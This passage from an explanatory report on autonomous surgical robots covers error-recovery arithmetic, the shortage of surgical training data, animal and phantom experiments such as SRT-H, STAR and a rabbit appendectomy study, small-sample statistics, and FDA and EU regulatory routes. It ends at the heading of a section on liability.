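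The calculation changes if the robot can detect a mistake and try again. Let p be the chance that one attempt at a step works, and c the share of failures that the robot detects and can still repair. With one retry, the step succeeds with probability p + (1 − p)cp.

| Success per attempt | All 17 steps, no correction | Half of failures caught | Nine in ten caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 42% | 64% | 88% |
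| 99% | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99% | 99.8% |

Catching nine out of ten failures helps about as much as making each step fail a tenth as often, and it may be easier. According to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), its developers thought it better to build systems that recover from small mistakes than to try to eliminate them all. While collecting training data, people deliberately put the robot in bad situations, such as a missed grasp, and then showed it how to recover. During an operation, one part of the system watches the video and can replace the normal instruction with a correction, such as "move the left gripper closer."

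SRT-H corrected itself about six times per procedure, ZME Science reported, yet completed all eight procedures. If each of those mistakes had ended the procedure, it would probably have finished fewer than one in a hundred. Eight procedures are too few to show how often a correction fails.

Correction works only for mistakes that the robot can see and undo, such as a clip that misses the artery on the first try, an example Krieger gave in an interview with Science Friday. If the robot cuts into a tumor, Kilmer and colleagues point out, the surgeon may not learn of it until a pathologist examines the tissue hours or days later, and by then cancer cells may have spread. For such a cut, c is close to zero, so the result depends only on the reliability of the first attempt. Human surgeons make such cuts too, and Kilmer's group cites a rate of 5.5% for kidney operations that leave tumor at the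 edge of the removed tissue.

The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, but unusual anatomy could make many steps harder in the same patient. Failures would then cluster in certain patients, who could face a very high risk even if the average success rate looked reassuring. Dupont says a robot must recognize when a case is beyond its abilities, and that this is still a research problem.

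### The data shortage

Language models learned from text that was already on the internet, but surgical robots need video matched with a record of the instruments' movements. For more than a decade, the main public collection of surgical robot data contained about three hours of it. The largest public dataset from a single surgical robot before *Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had about 20 hours. The paper attributes the shortage to privacy rules, ethical review, safety requirements and the difficulty of extracting data from proprietary robots.

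Data from other kinds of robots did not make up for the lack of surgical data. Nelson's group cites suturing tests in which leading general-purpose robot models did much worse than a smaller model trained only on about six hours of suturing. Most general robot data show rigid objects in front of fixed cameras, in tasks where mistakes are usually easy to undo.

Open-H-Embodiment combines 780 hours of data from more than 50 institutions and 20 kinds of robots. Nelson and colleagues used 601 of those hours to train GR00T-H, a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. GR00T-H completed a suture on a silicone pad, from picking up the needle to tying the knot, in five of 20 attempts, and three other models never completed one. GR00T-H also improved more with additional suturing examples. With about two hours of examples, it and a smaller standard model both averaged about 47%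 success on individual parts of the task. With about six hours, GR00T-H reached about 73% and the smaller model about 50%.

GR00T-H still often fails on real tissue. Nelson and colleagues divided suturing on pork belly into 29 steps and tested each one separately, ten times. The model's average success rate was 64%. It tied knots perfectly but cut the thread in only two or three attempts out of ten. If the other 19 steps never failed and no retries were allowed, multiplying the success rates of the ten weak steps they single out would give about one complete suture in 4,500 tries. The model cannot detect torn tissue or a patient's movement, and nobody has tested it on living tissue, which bleeds and moves. The dataset has only three hours of operations on live animals, few examples of failure and almost no force measurements.

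Ordinary surgical video is far more plentiful, but it doesn't record the instruments' movements. *SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimated those movements by adjusting a computer model of the instrument until it matched each frame. The estimates were off by an average of 6 to 10 millimeters, which is a lot in surgery. Even so, adding 500 video clips to 500 demonstrations on a practice pad made robots better at picking up needles from animal tissue, while doubling the number of practice-pad demonstrations made them worse. Clips without the movement estimates helped very little, so the benefit did not come just from seeing realistic tissue.

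The largest gain, an average of 41.7 percentage points, was in cutting the duct or artery of pig gallbladders. Those clips came from a research dataset of robotic gallbladder surgery rather than ordinary hospital recordings, so the gain from hospital video may be smaller.

World models, which learn to predict what the camera will see next, are another way to use video. Nelson and colleagues trained one that takes a picture and a planned movement and generates the next frames, so developers can screen policies before using a real robot. Over about seven seconds of generated video, its predictions were less accurate for tissue than for benchtop scenes, and the measures they used don't show whether the tissue responded realistically. In *Surgical WAM*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict both video and the robot's movements. Learning from unlabeled video first raised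 its average success on four simulated tasks from 63.5% to 77.8%.

### Whether weak demand caused the shortage

Skeptics of the capability argument can reply that hardware and data were scarce because nobody paid for them. Enough robotic surgery takes place to have supplied the recordings. In 2025, surgeons performed an average of roughly 360 da Vinci operations an hour, day and night. If each lasted only an hour, two and a half hours of operations at that rate would exceed the 780 hours in Open-H-Embodiment. Chen and colleagues say that manufacturers, as well as regulations, often restrict access to the movement data. One manufacturer, CMR Surgical, chose to share its recordings and supplied 489 of Open-H-Embodiment's 780 hours.

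The hardware suited the teleoperated robots that companies were selling. A surgeon at a console watches the instrument and corrects its position by eye, so these robots can work well with imprecise joint sensors and no force sensing. Manufacturers had less reason to pay for better sensors if no product needed them. Dupont says that justifying the development of a new medical robot takes a multibillion-dollar market, which few procedures offer.

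This explains the missing data well, the missing sensors partly, and the other problems less well. General-purpose robotics had far more data, and its models still failed at suturing. More recordings would probably have been less useful before the recent advances in machine learning, which Dupont credits with making progress in medical autonomy possible. Investment alone would not have made a hidden tumor visible or a bad cut reversible. Soft tissue was a real obstacle, and weak demand probably made it last longer, but the difficulty of soft tissue cannot explain why robots that could already mill bone failed to become routine.

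## What autonomous robots have done in experiments, 2016 to 2026

Despite the difficulty of soft tissue, experimental robots have stitched bowel, clipped and cut ducts, removed model tumors and cut off appendixes while a human watched instead of steering. None of these robots has operated on a patient. Most of the experiments involved fewer than ten operations, and in every experiment people did some of the work, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows what tissue the robot worked on and what the people did.

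### Joining bowel

After removing a diseased length of bowel, surgeons must sew the two ends back together. A badly placed stitch in this join, called an anastomosis, can let the bowel's contents leak. In 2016, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) sewed pig bowel in open surgery. *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer* notes that it outperformed surgeons only under carefully controlled conditions, and ASME's *Robot Performs Laparoscopic Surgery* describes the tissue as stabilized.

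In 2022, the team reported that a new version of STAR had stitched bowel by laparoscopy, through small cuts, where a robot has less room and a poorer view. The robot relied on fluorescent markers on the bowel and an endoscope that could detect them. Its software generated several plans for the stitches, the operator picked one, and the robot carried it out. On synthetic bowel, STAR spaced its stitches more evenly than surgeons did with hand-held instruments or a da Vinci robot.

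STAR then operated on four live pigs, which the team observed for a week. It placed about 66% of the stitches correctly on the first attempt. The comparison with expert surgeons came from the synthetic bowel, although *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that STAR beat them in the pigs.

### Clipping and cutting a gallbladder's duct and artery

SRT-H, the imitation-learning robot from Johns Hopkins and Stanford, needed no markers or special endoscope. Its developers recorded about 17 hours of people operating a da Vinci on 34 pig gallbladders outside the body, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*. They split the recordings into short demonstrations, about 16,000 according to that account and 18,000 according to the *SRT-H* project page.

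Every three seconds, the system's planner processed the five latest video frames and chose the next instruction. It was right about the next step 97% of the time and about whether the robot needed a correction 95% of the time. It chose the right correction from 18 options only 70% of the time. A wrong choice often did little harm, probably because the planner checked new frames three seconds later.

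Nobody steered SRT-H during the eight successful procedures that the team reported in 2025, but it paused for people to load new clips and to swap the clip applier for the cutting tool, as a surgical nurse would. In a preliminary comparison, it took about 41% longer than an expert surgeon, though its movements were shorter and smoother. The team altered the instruments for that test so that they did not clip or cut the tissue, which let the surgeon and the robot work on the same tissue. The comparison therefore measured movement and speed, but not whether the clips would have held.

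SRT-H clipped and cut the duct and artery, which is only the middle of a gallbladder removal. A surgeon first has to free them from the surrounding fat and identify each one, and afterward has to peel the gallbladder off the liver and take it out. SRT-H did neither the earlier steps nor the later ones, and its developers claimed only "step-level autonomy". The organs also didn't bleed or move with breathing. In one test the team added red dye to imitate blood, and the robot still performed well, but the dye didn't keep flowing as blood does from a cut vessel.

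All eight specimens were pig organs, and SRT-H removed none of the gallbladders, but several press accounts made the experiment sound much bigger. ZME Science reported a "full operation" with "zero help" and listed tool-switching among the robot's own achievements. New Atlas' *Autonomous robot surgeon removes organs with 100% success rate* described complete gallbladder removals on a "realistic human-like model" and presented the work on pig organs as an earlier experiment. Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) has an equally bold headline, but its text correctly says the robot completed "a portion of a gallbladder surgery".

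### Assisting a surgeon in live animals

Also in 2025, Yonghao Long and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong trained policies by trial and error in a simulator, then tested them in a live animal. The robot pulled tissue aside, picked up gauze and placed clips, all jobs that a surgical assistant might do. It used no electric cutting tools.

CUHK's *Embodied Intelligence Platform for Surgical Robot Automation* describes a system with four parts. The first identifies the relevant objects in the camera image, and the second converts the result into the policy's input. The policy then selects a movement, and a controller uses the camera to guide the instrument as it moves. This division probably helped the policies work outside the simulator, because they did not have to process raw images of living tissue.

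CU Medicine, the university's medical faculty, called this the first test of several automated surgical tasks on a live animal. MedTech Spectrum called it the "world's first clinical validation of autonomous surgery", but "clinical" normally means that patients took part, and the article describes animal testing.

Another team automated the job of holding the camera. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, software controlled the view throughout complete soft-tissue operations on live animals while a surgeon operated. It gave a better view than a human assistant did, and the surgeon reported a lower workload. This robot worked for longer than any of the others, but mistakes with the camera are also much less serious, because the surgeon can ask for a better view, whereas a cut artery needs immediate repair.

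### Cutting out a kidney tumor

Before 2026, only three studies had a robot remove a three-dimensional, tumor-like mass by itself, according to Kilmer and colleagues. In one, a robot peeled a rubber tumor off a soft pad. In another, a robot cut blocks of a set depth from pig tongues that contained no tumor. In the third, a robot cleared blocked airways, where surgeons can accept leaving some tumor behind. None of these robots had to cut underneath a hidden tumor, as kidney surgeons do.

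The robot from Kilmer's group succeeded on eight hydrogel kidneys, two copies each of four patients' kidneys, making 77 cuts in all. The group also tested a version that relied on a single picture taken at the start, to find out whether the robot needed to update its picture of the kidney after each stage of cutting. That version failed in all four operations. It punctured three tumors, and the supervisor stopped the fourth operation when the cutting tool came too close to the gripper.

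These small numbers are enough to show that the updates mattered. If the updates had made no difference, the chance of all four failures occurring in the version without them would have been 1 in 495.

The eight successes also depended on the human supervisor, who had to approve every plan before the robot cut. The supervisor asked for a new plan 20 times because the robot's picture of the kidney didn't match what the supervisor could see. Only two of the eight operations needed no new plan. Nobody knows how many of the rejected plans would have cut into a tumor. Three times, the suction gripper lost its hold on a small tumor, and a person had to reattach the gripper. The robot cut at 2 millimeters per second, which gave the supervisor about three seconds to react before the tool could cross the 6-millimeter safety margin.

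A kidney surgeon who operated on four of the models also got clear margins every time, and averaged under four minutes, compared with the robot's twelve. The robot removed more than twice as much healthy tissue, partly because the team had set it to leave a 6-millimeter margin while the surgeon had no set target. Its thinnest margins were safer, averaging 2.2 millimeters compared with the surgeon's 0.6. Kilmer and colleagues say the comparison is too small to show that either was better. The hydrogel did not bleed, and the group next plans to test the robot in live pigs.

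### Removing the appendix of live rabbits

In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a robot controlled by a learned policy cut living tissue with an electric current. The team, from Seoul National University and the company Rosota, believes it was the first to do this. It wanted to solve the data shortage by recording surgeons who don't use robots. Surgeons used hand-held instruments for about three quarters of the minimally invasive abdominal operations in a sample of US hospital admissions from 2012 to 2019.

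Yee's group built a small sensor unit to record how those instruments move. It clips onto the shaft outside the body. A motion sensor measures how the shaft turns and tilts, a rangefinder measures how deep it has gone, and a magnet on the handle shows how far the jaws are open. The surgeon otherwise works as usual.

Each sensor had a different delay. In the first version of the device, the depth reading lagged about a third of a second behind the angle readings, so the recordings showed the instrument turning before it went in, although the surgeon had done both at once. The team measured each delay by having a robot arm move the instrument along known paths, then shifted the readings back into line. In simulation, a policy trained on the corrected recordings lifted the appendix in 13 of 16 runs, compared with three for the same policy trained on uncorrected recordings.

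Developers often check a policy by comparing the movements it predicts with the ones a surgeon made. That check would have missed this problem, because the policy trained on uncorrected data scored slightly better on it. Similarly, as Yee and colleagues retrained more of the network that processes the images, the predictions moved closer to the surgeon's movements, but the share of simulated runs with a dangerous movement, such as pushing too hard on tissue, rose from 6% to 69%. They therefore chose among 31 designs by letting each one operate in the simulator. They also tried GR00T-H, the general medical robot model, and none of the 24 saved versions they tested ever closed the robot's jaws on tissue.

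For the live operations, the researchers trained the chosen design from scratch on 849 demonstrations from four live rabbits. The recordings total 135 minutes, an average of less than ten seconds each. On each rabbit, the surgeon rehearsed the cut many times with the current off and then cut off the appendix once, so at most four demonstrations can show the current dividing an appendix. The policy learned from very little live cutting, but its training data covered the anatomy of only four animals.

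The policy's input covered only the last fifth of a second, which was too little to show how far the operation had progressed. It therefore needed a separate input for which of four phases was under way: approaching the appendix to grasp it, lifting it, approaching it to cut, or cutting. The team had trained a second network to identify the phase from the video, but it failed. In tests on rabbit cadavers, it typically jumped ahead to the final phase within about 11 seconds. In the live rabbits, its output matched the surgeon's choice at only 24.6% of the policy's control steps, no better than picking a phase at random. The endoscope images from these operations differed too much from its training images. The surgeon therefore set the phase by pressing a key.

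The robot operated on four more rabbits in a single day. In each case, the surgeon placed the instruments, checked their position, handed over control and could take it back at any moment.

| | Rabbit 1 | Rabbit 2 | Rabbit 3 | Rabbit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy completed the appendectomy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time under the policy's control | 34 seconds | 17 seconds | 15 seconds | None |
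| Time with the current on | 4.6 seconds | 3.0 seconds | 3.2 seconds | None |
| Alive after a week | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the first three rabbits, the robot grasped, lifted and cut off the appendix in one continuous run without the surgeon touching the instruments. In the fourth, one arm was in an awkward position at the handover, and a safety limit on its joints stopped it before the policy could act. The surgeon finished that operation by hand. While the policy was in control, the instruments stayed within 0.84 millimeters of the point where they entered the body. The team's limit was 5 millimeters, which the arms exceeded that day only when a human was steering.

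The policy handled the instruments well for those 66 seconds, but the surgeon decided when to lift and when to cut. Yee and colleagues call this shared autonomy and do not claim full autonomy. Surgeons removing a human appendix also have to find it, often when it is inflamed, and close the stump. None of the policy's four phases covers those tasks.

SRT-H chose each next step itself, but it operated on still organs with no blood flow. The policy in the rabbit study worked in living, breathing animals, although it could not keep track of where it was in a procedure much shorter than SRT-H's.

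### What eight successes can show

Suppose a robot fails in a fraction p of operations, and each operation is independent of the others. The chance that it succeeds n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n successes, statisticians commonly look for the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

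For eight successes, p is 31%, so a robot that failed in 31% of operations would still have about one chance in 20 of completing eight without a failure. For large n, p is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three.

| Result | Where it comes from | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 3 successes in 4 | Live rabbits | 75% |
| 8 in 8 | SRT-H, and the kidney robot with updated pictures | 31% |
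| 100 in 100 | Hypothetical | 3% |
| 600 in 600 | Hypothetical | 0.5% |
| 1,000 in 1,000 | Hypothetical | 0.3% |

Counting individual steps instead of whole procedures gives the same upper estimate of the failure rate. SRT-H completed 136 steps without a final failure, so its failure rate per step could plausibly be as high as 2.2%. A robot that fails 2.2% of the time at each of 17 steps will fail in 31% of procedures.

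Human surgeons rarely make the most feared mistake in gallbladder removal, an injury to the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the intestine. In *Intraoperative Cholangiography and Risk of Common Bile Duct Injury During Cholecystectomy*, Flum, Dellinger and colleagues (2003) found 7,911 such injuries in about 1.57 million operations on US Medicare patients, a rate of 0.5%. A robot would need about 600 operations without an injury to show that its rate was below 0.5%, and about 1,000 to show that it was below 0.3%.

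A robot that only just met that standard, with a true injury rate of 0.3%, would almost certainly fail such a test, because it would have about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 operations without an injury. The robot would have to be much safer than the standard, or its developers would need a larger trial that allowed for some injuries.

SRT-H's eight successes are almost no evidence about whether it would be as safe as a surgeon, and repeating the experiment 1,000 times would not answer that question either. When surgeons injure the common bile duct, it is often because they mistake it for the duct they mean to cut. The main protection against that mistake is careful dissection beforehand, which SRT-H did not do. The eight successes are good evidence that a robot can learn a long sequence of delicate movements and recover from small mistakes, since a robot that succeeded less than two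 thirds of the time would probably have failed at least once.

### Trials in people

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published trial in which a learned policy cut or stitched soft tissue in a human patient. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, September 2026) reports that surgeons still control operations in hospitals. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, a review from July, describes laparoscopic robots as largely teleoperated. It predicts that automation will come first to simple, well-defined tasks such as keeping the camera steady.

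Robots that follow a fixed plan have removed soft tissue from patients. Kilmer and colleagues date the start of autonomous surgery to 1991, with PROBOT, a robot that removed prostate tissue through the urethra. AquaBeam, which cuts prostate tissue with a jet of water, is on the market today. Both follow a preset plan on a single organ, so they don't need to identify what is in view or decide what to do next. Their use shows that patients and surgeons can accept a machine removing soft tissue without continuous steering, at least for one narrow job.

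*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, also mentions a first human study of a robotic tool that opens a path to the inner ear by itself, so that a surgeon can place a hearing implant. The inner ear lies inside the bone of the skull, so the task is closer to bone milling than to operating on a gallbladder.

SRT-H's developers expect such a robot to operate on patients within the decade, according to New Atlas. They would first have to show that it can work in living animals and then persuade a regulator to allow a human trial.

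## The view that regulation held autonomy back

In the United States, a robot like SRT-H needs the FDA's permission twice, once for a trial on patients and again before anyone can sell it. People who blame regulation for the stall argue that the FDA's rules make it cheap to bring a surgeon-controlled robot to market and expensive to bring one that makes decisions, so companies have kept building the surgeon-controlled kind.

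### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts medical devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk). According to Lee and colleagues, the agency regulates all surgical robots as Class II.

Most of them reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which a company argues that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The FDA's *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices* (2015) explains the test. The two devices must have the same intended use. Their technology must be the same, or differ only in ways that don't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The new device must also be as safe and effective as the predicate.

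A new type of device with no predicate starts in Class III, however simple it is. If its risk is low or moderate, the company can file a De Novo request to move it to a lower class. To place it in Class II, the FDA must find that general rules plus "special controls" written for that type of device would keep it reasonably safe. If the FDA grants the request, the device becomes a predicate, and makers of similar devices can cite it in 510(k) submissions.

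Otherwise the company needs premarket approval (PMA). It then cannot rely on its device's resemblance to an older one and must show, normally with clinical trials, that the device itself is safe and effective.

| | 510(k) | De Novo | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fee from October 2026 | $28,653 | $191,020 | $636,732 |
| Fee for a small business | $7,163 | $47,755 | $159,183 |
| FDA's review goal | 90 days | 150 days | 180 days |
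| Example | da Vinci 5 | MIRA, a miniature robot for bowel surgery | Lasers that reshape the cornea |

The fees come from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* and the review-time goals from rapath's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA VI)*. The goals exclude the time the FDA spends waiting for a company's answers, so reviews often take longer than the goals suggest. The da Vinci 5 review took 199 days, according to *K232610 da Vinci Surgical System Model IS5000*. *FDA Product Code NAY* gives an average of 115 days for the 44 clearances in da Vinci's category since 2021. MIRA's De Novo review took 318 days.

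Filing for premarket approval costs 22 times as much as filing a 510(k), but even the higher fee is less than the price of one da Vinci, and producing the evidence costs more than filing. Innolitics' *DEN230025 · Virtual Incision · SAB · Feb 23, 2024 · General, Plastic Surgery* reproduces the FDA's order for MIRA, a robot that a surgeon steers throughout the operation. The FDA still required clinical results, animal tests of every surgical task in the robot's intended use, and tests of whether people could operate it safely. It also ordered a further study after launch, with up to four years to enroll the patients. The order allowed the company to market MIRA for one part of a bowel operation, freeing the colon, in adults who are at least five feet tall and weigh at least 100 pounds.

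Companies with surgeon-controlled robots have often needed only modest trials. Intuitive tested the da Vinci 5 on animals and cadavers and then in 53 patients, according to *da Vinci 5*, a review by SAGES, a society of American surgeons. Medtronic enrolled 137 patients to win clearance for its Hugo robot, eWeek's *Medtronic's 'Hugo' Surgical Robot Receives FDA Clearance* reported. By the same calculation that gave 31% for SRT-H's eight successes, if none of 53 patients suffers a particular injury, the injury's true rate could still plausibly be as high as 5.5%, or 2.2% if none of 137 patients does.

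Those numbers are tolerable when a trained surgeon makes every cut, because surgeons already have a long safety record. A robot that cut the duct by itself would have no record, so its developers would need about 600 injury-free operations to show that it matched surgeons on bile duct injuries.

### Why predicates favor the console

The regulatory classification of today's da Vinci goes back to devices that hold a laparoscope, the camera used in keyhole surgery. The FDA originally judged surgical robots equivalent to these devices, starting in 1993 with AESOP, an arm that moved the camera when the surgeon spoke or pressed a pedal. In 1997 it cleared Intuitive's Monarch, which added two arms with wristed instruments and a console. It cleared the da Vinci in 2000, at first for operations such as gallbladder removal, and Intuitive added more specialties through further 510(k)s. When the FDA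 (2026) cleared a version of the da Vinci 5 on July 31, its letter still listed the robot under "Endoscope And Accessories".

In the early clearances, the FDA treated these robots as surgical tools. Companies had to show that the robot could grasp, cut and stop bleeding in a few representative procedures, but not that it could identify what to cut, because that was the surgeon's job.

If Intuitive added a policy like SRT-H's to the da Vinci, the intended use might stay the same. But the FDA would have to ask whether the robot can tell the right duct from the wrong one, a question no earlier da Vinci raised. It could then reject the older da Vinci as a predicate, leaving Intuitive to seek De Novo classification or premarket approval. In *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (2026), Agler, deputy director of the FDA office that reviews surgical devices, warned developers in August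 that adding autonomy to a Class II device may mean it needs premarket approval.

The legal definitions also favor robots that a surgeon controls. MIRA's class covers machines that allow "a qualified user to perform surgical techniques", and the FDA's entry for another new class of soft-tissue robot describes instruments "controlled by a qualified surgeon". A robot that moved its own instruments would fit neither description well. The FDA's entry for robots that mill the thighbone for a hip implant specifies only "user supervision", but it applies to hard tissue. The first company with an autonomous soft-tissue robot would probably have to persuade the FDA to create a new class, which its competitors could then use.

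A company can still benefit from being first. The FDA's records for a device class it created for Momentis Surgical show one De Novo followed by seven 510(k) clearances, all for Momentis.

The 510(k) route can also let autonomy in gradually. Researchers call it "predicate creep" when a series of small changes, each equivalent to the last, ends in a very different device. Lee's group and *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* both treat this as a safety problem, but a route loose enough to lead from a camera stand to the da Vinci is hard to call a barrier. Some autonomy has already come this way. Moon Surgical's Maestro robot, which Agler used as an example, recognizes the surgeon's instruments in the camera image and moves the camera by itself to keep a chosen one centered. Maestro has 510(k) clearance, as AESOP did three decades earlier.

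### Device law and the practice of medicine

The FDA regulates devices, while US states license doctors and the medical profession sets standards for their decisions. Cancer surgery is an example of this division. The FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* states that the agency has never authorized a surgical robot specifically to treat cancer. The FDA has used 30 days of follow-up to clear robots for operations that cancer patients often have, such as removal of the uterus or prostate. The surgeon decides whether to use the robot on a patient with a tumor, and the FDA generally doesn't regulate that decision.

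If a robot made that decision, it could fall under both systems. Lee's group reports a concern that robots at levels 4 and 5 might count as practicing medicine, which is more a matter for medical societies than for the FDA. A company could have FDA authorization and still face a state medical board that considered its robot to be practicing medicine without a license.

This problem exists in theory but doesn't appear to have delayed any robot so far. A licensed surgeon still makes the medical decisions with the level 2 and 3 robots in Lee's review, and autonomy can advance considerably under that supervision. The problem would arise if a robot changed the plan during an operation without the surgeon's approval.

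### Permission to test and permission to update

Developers need an investigational device exemption (IDE) to try an unauthorized robot on patients. If the study poses significant risk, they send the FDA their laboratory and animal results, a study plan and a risk analysis, and an ethics board must also approve the study. The FDA normally has 30 days to respond. Developers can ask for advice beforehand, and written feedback usually takes 70 days, according to Agler.

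An investigational device exemption requires neither a predicate device nor a large trial. A team could request one to let its robot place clips in a handful of patients while a surgeon stood ready to take over. The cost of premarket approval therefore doesn't directly explain why no team appears to have published such a trial, and the scarcity of results from living animals is a better explanation.

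Learning systems raise another problem because their developers will want to keep improving them after they go on sale. Most AI software that the FDA has authorized is locked, and according to *Evolving surgical teams*, altering its parameters means another review. A predetermined change control plan avoids this for changes the company can foresee. The plan describes the changes and the tests each new version must pass. Once the FDA authorizes it, the company can make those changes without a new application. For example, the company could retrain a clipping robot on another thousand recorded operations and release the new version if it passed the tests, but it could not use the plan to add a different operation.

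Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first of these plans to 2020, several years before Congress authorized them, which suggests the FDA was willing to improvise when its rules didn't suit learning software. Surgical robots have been slower to benefit. For example, the FDA's record of a da Vinci 5 clearance in January 2026 shows no such plan.

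### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It proposes judging each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, describes four degrees of independence: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The examples it takes from the FDA paper concern drugs and emergency care, not surgery. A robot that cut a duct while a surgeon watched would presumably count as acting under supervision, with severe consequences if it was wrong.

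The FDA suggests testing these devices somewhat the way doctors are tested, first on standardized benchmarks and then in increasingly realistic settings. One of the benchmarks covers AI agents, and part of it tests whether they stop for human approval before doing anything irreversible. One of the realistic checks is "shadow deployment", in which the software runs on real cases but clinicians don't see its output.

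Shadow deployment would work better for diagnosis than for surgery. A robot's software could watch a surgeon and propose each next movement, but the surgeon's movements would keep returning it to familiar situations, so the test would not show what happened after the robot's first mistake. Yee's group ran into the same problem in the rabbit experiments, where a close match to a surgeon's movements was a poor guide to safety.

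The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterward. Innolitics strongly favors this, arguing that trials can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue and that monitoring catches failures no trial would predict. The argument is weaker for surgery, because a robot that sometimes cuts the wrong duct will have injured patients before monitoring reveals the problem.

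None of this is policy yet. Covington points out that the paper doesn't explain how its risk grid relates to Classes I to III, and that formal rules could be months or years away. A company deciding now whether to develop an autonomous robot still can't be sure which regulatory route it will have to take.

### The European Union

Europe has no close counterpart to the 510(k)'s chain of predicates. Under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, a company presents clinical evidence to a notified body, a private organization authorized by a national government to assess devices. Surgeon-controlled robots usually belong to Class IIb, the second-highest risk class. The regulation puts a treatment device in Class III if it has a diagnostic function that largely determines how it manages the patient, and lists closed-loop systems as an example. A robot that identified a duct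 and then decided to cut it could well fall under that rule, so autonomy can raise a device's class in Europe too.

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for AI in devices that need a notified body's assessment. Among other things, companies must keep records of how the system behaves and make sure a person can oversee and stop it. The oversight requirement allows supervised autonomy but would rule out a robot operating with nobody watching.

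When lawmakers adopted the Act in 2024, they scheduled these requirements to apply to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028 at the latest, and the EU's legislators took up the proposal in 2026. Either way, the Act came too late to explain why autonomy stalled in the decades before it.

### Whether regulators have turned autonomy away

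Of the seven robots that Lee's group placed at level 2 or 3, six, including the bone-milling TSolution One, reached the US market through 510(k), the cheapest of the three routes. The seventh, AquaBeam, needed De Novo classification. The FDA files on the more autonomous robots did contain more evidence. All three level 3 robots had clinical data, compared with 31% of those at level 1.

Premarket approval hasn't always been a barrier either. The lasers that reshape the cornea, which Gumbs and colleagues rate as level 4, went through it in the 1990s, and laser eye surgery became routine. The procedure had an obvious market, so companies had good reason to pay for the trials.

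No company appears to have said publicly that the FDA refused to authorize its autonomous soft-tissue robot. This is weak evidence, because the FDA's public 510(k) database lists clearances but not rejections, and the agency keeps most applications for human trials confidential. The closest known case of a regulatory delay is ROBODOC, a bone surgery robot that was already in use on patients in the 1990s but did not get US clearance until 2008.

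Comparing the United States with Europe gives a better test, because European rules let some robots onto the market much earlier. CMR Surgical's Versius was on sale in Europe from 2019 but did not receive US De Novo authorization until October 2024, and Hugo reached European hospitals about four years before its US clearance in late 2025. If US regulation had been the main obstacle to autonomous soft-tissue surgery, robots capable of it should also have reached Europe years earlier. They did not appear there, and the robots that did arrive early were surgeon-controlled.

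### The reply that companies never apply

Defenders of the regulation view can answer that a rule may stop a product before any company applies for approval. Companies decide what to build years before they file, and they know roughly what regulators will require. MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices*, a guide for manufacturers, says that a level 4 robot will probably need premarket approval and extensive clinical trials. Lee's group expects that burden to fall hardest on small companies and on specialties with small markets. The comparison with Europe is also weaker evidence if companies won't develop robots that they can't sell to American hospitals.

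The argument that regulation held autonomy back is reasonable, and the lack of applications can't refute it. It is probably strongest for Intuitive and its rivals. A company whose robot is already in Class II can add a better camera or a new instrument through a 510(k), but adding a decision-making function could put the robot in a new class and require a much larger trial. The rules therefore give these companies a reason to improve the console first.

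However, large companies do pay for the harder regulatory routes when they expect to sell the product. In July 2026, Johnson & Johnson obtained a De Novo for Ottava, its surgeon-controlled soft-tissue robot, covering procedures from appendectomy to gastric bypass (Iversen, 2026, *Johnson & Johnson gets FDA nod for OTTAVA robotic surgical system*). If it was willing to pay for a De Novo to compete with da Vinci, that cost alone can't explain why no large company has released an autonomous rival.

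Regulation adds delay and uncertainty, but much of the cost that companies foresee would exist without the FDA. A hospital would still want to know whether a robot cuts the wrong duct once in 30 operations or once in 1,000, and someone would have to pay for the operations needed to find out. The study would also be hard to design. Nagy and Haidegger found in 2022 that researchers had no agreed measures for comparing an autonomous system with a surgeon or another system. Death rates, for instance, can mislead because expert surgeons may take on the riskiest patients.

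The timing also suggests that regulation can explain only part of the delay. In 2015, the FDA's discussion paper listed "autonomous sub-tasks" among the topics universities were researching, and a decade later SRT-H was still operating on organs outside the body. For most of that period, no soft-tissue robot was ready for regulatory review. The rules may have discouraged some early investment, but they are likely to matter more from now on, as developers of robots that can complete a procedure in a living animal become ready to apply to use them on patients.

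## The view that liability held autonomy back

Even after the FDA lets a company sell a robot, a court can make someone pay for injuries the robot causes. According to the liability argument, this risk has kept surgeons at the console. Legal responsibility tends to follow control. A surgeon steering a da Vinci controls every cut, so most claims over a bad cut fall on the surgeon and the hospital. If a robot chose and made the cut itself, the patient's lawyer would turn to the company that built it. A company that expects this will prefer to keep the surgeon in control, even if it could build a more autonomous robot.

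### Malpractice and product liability

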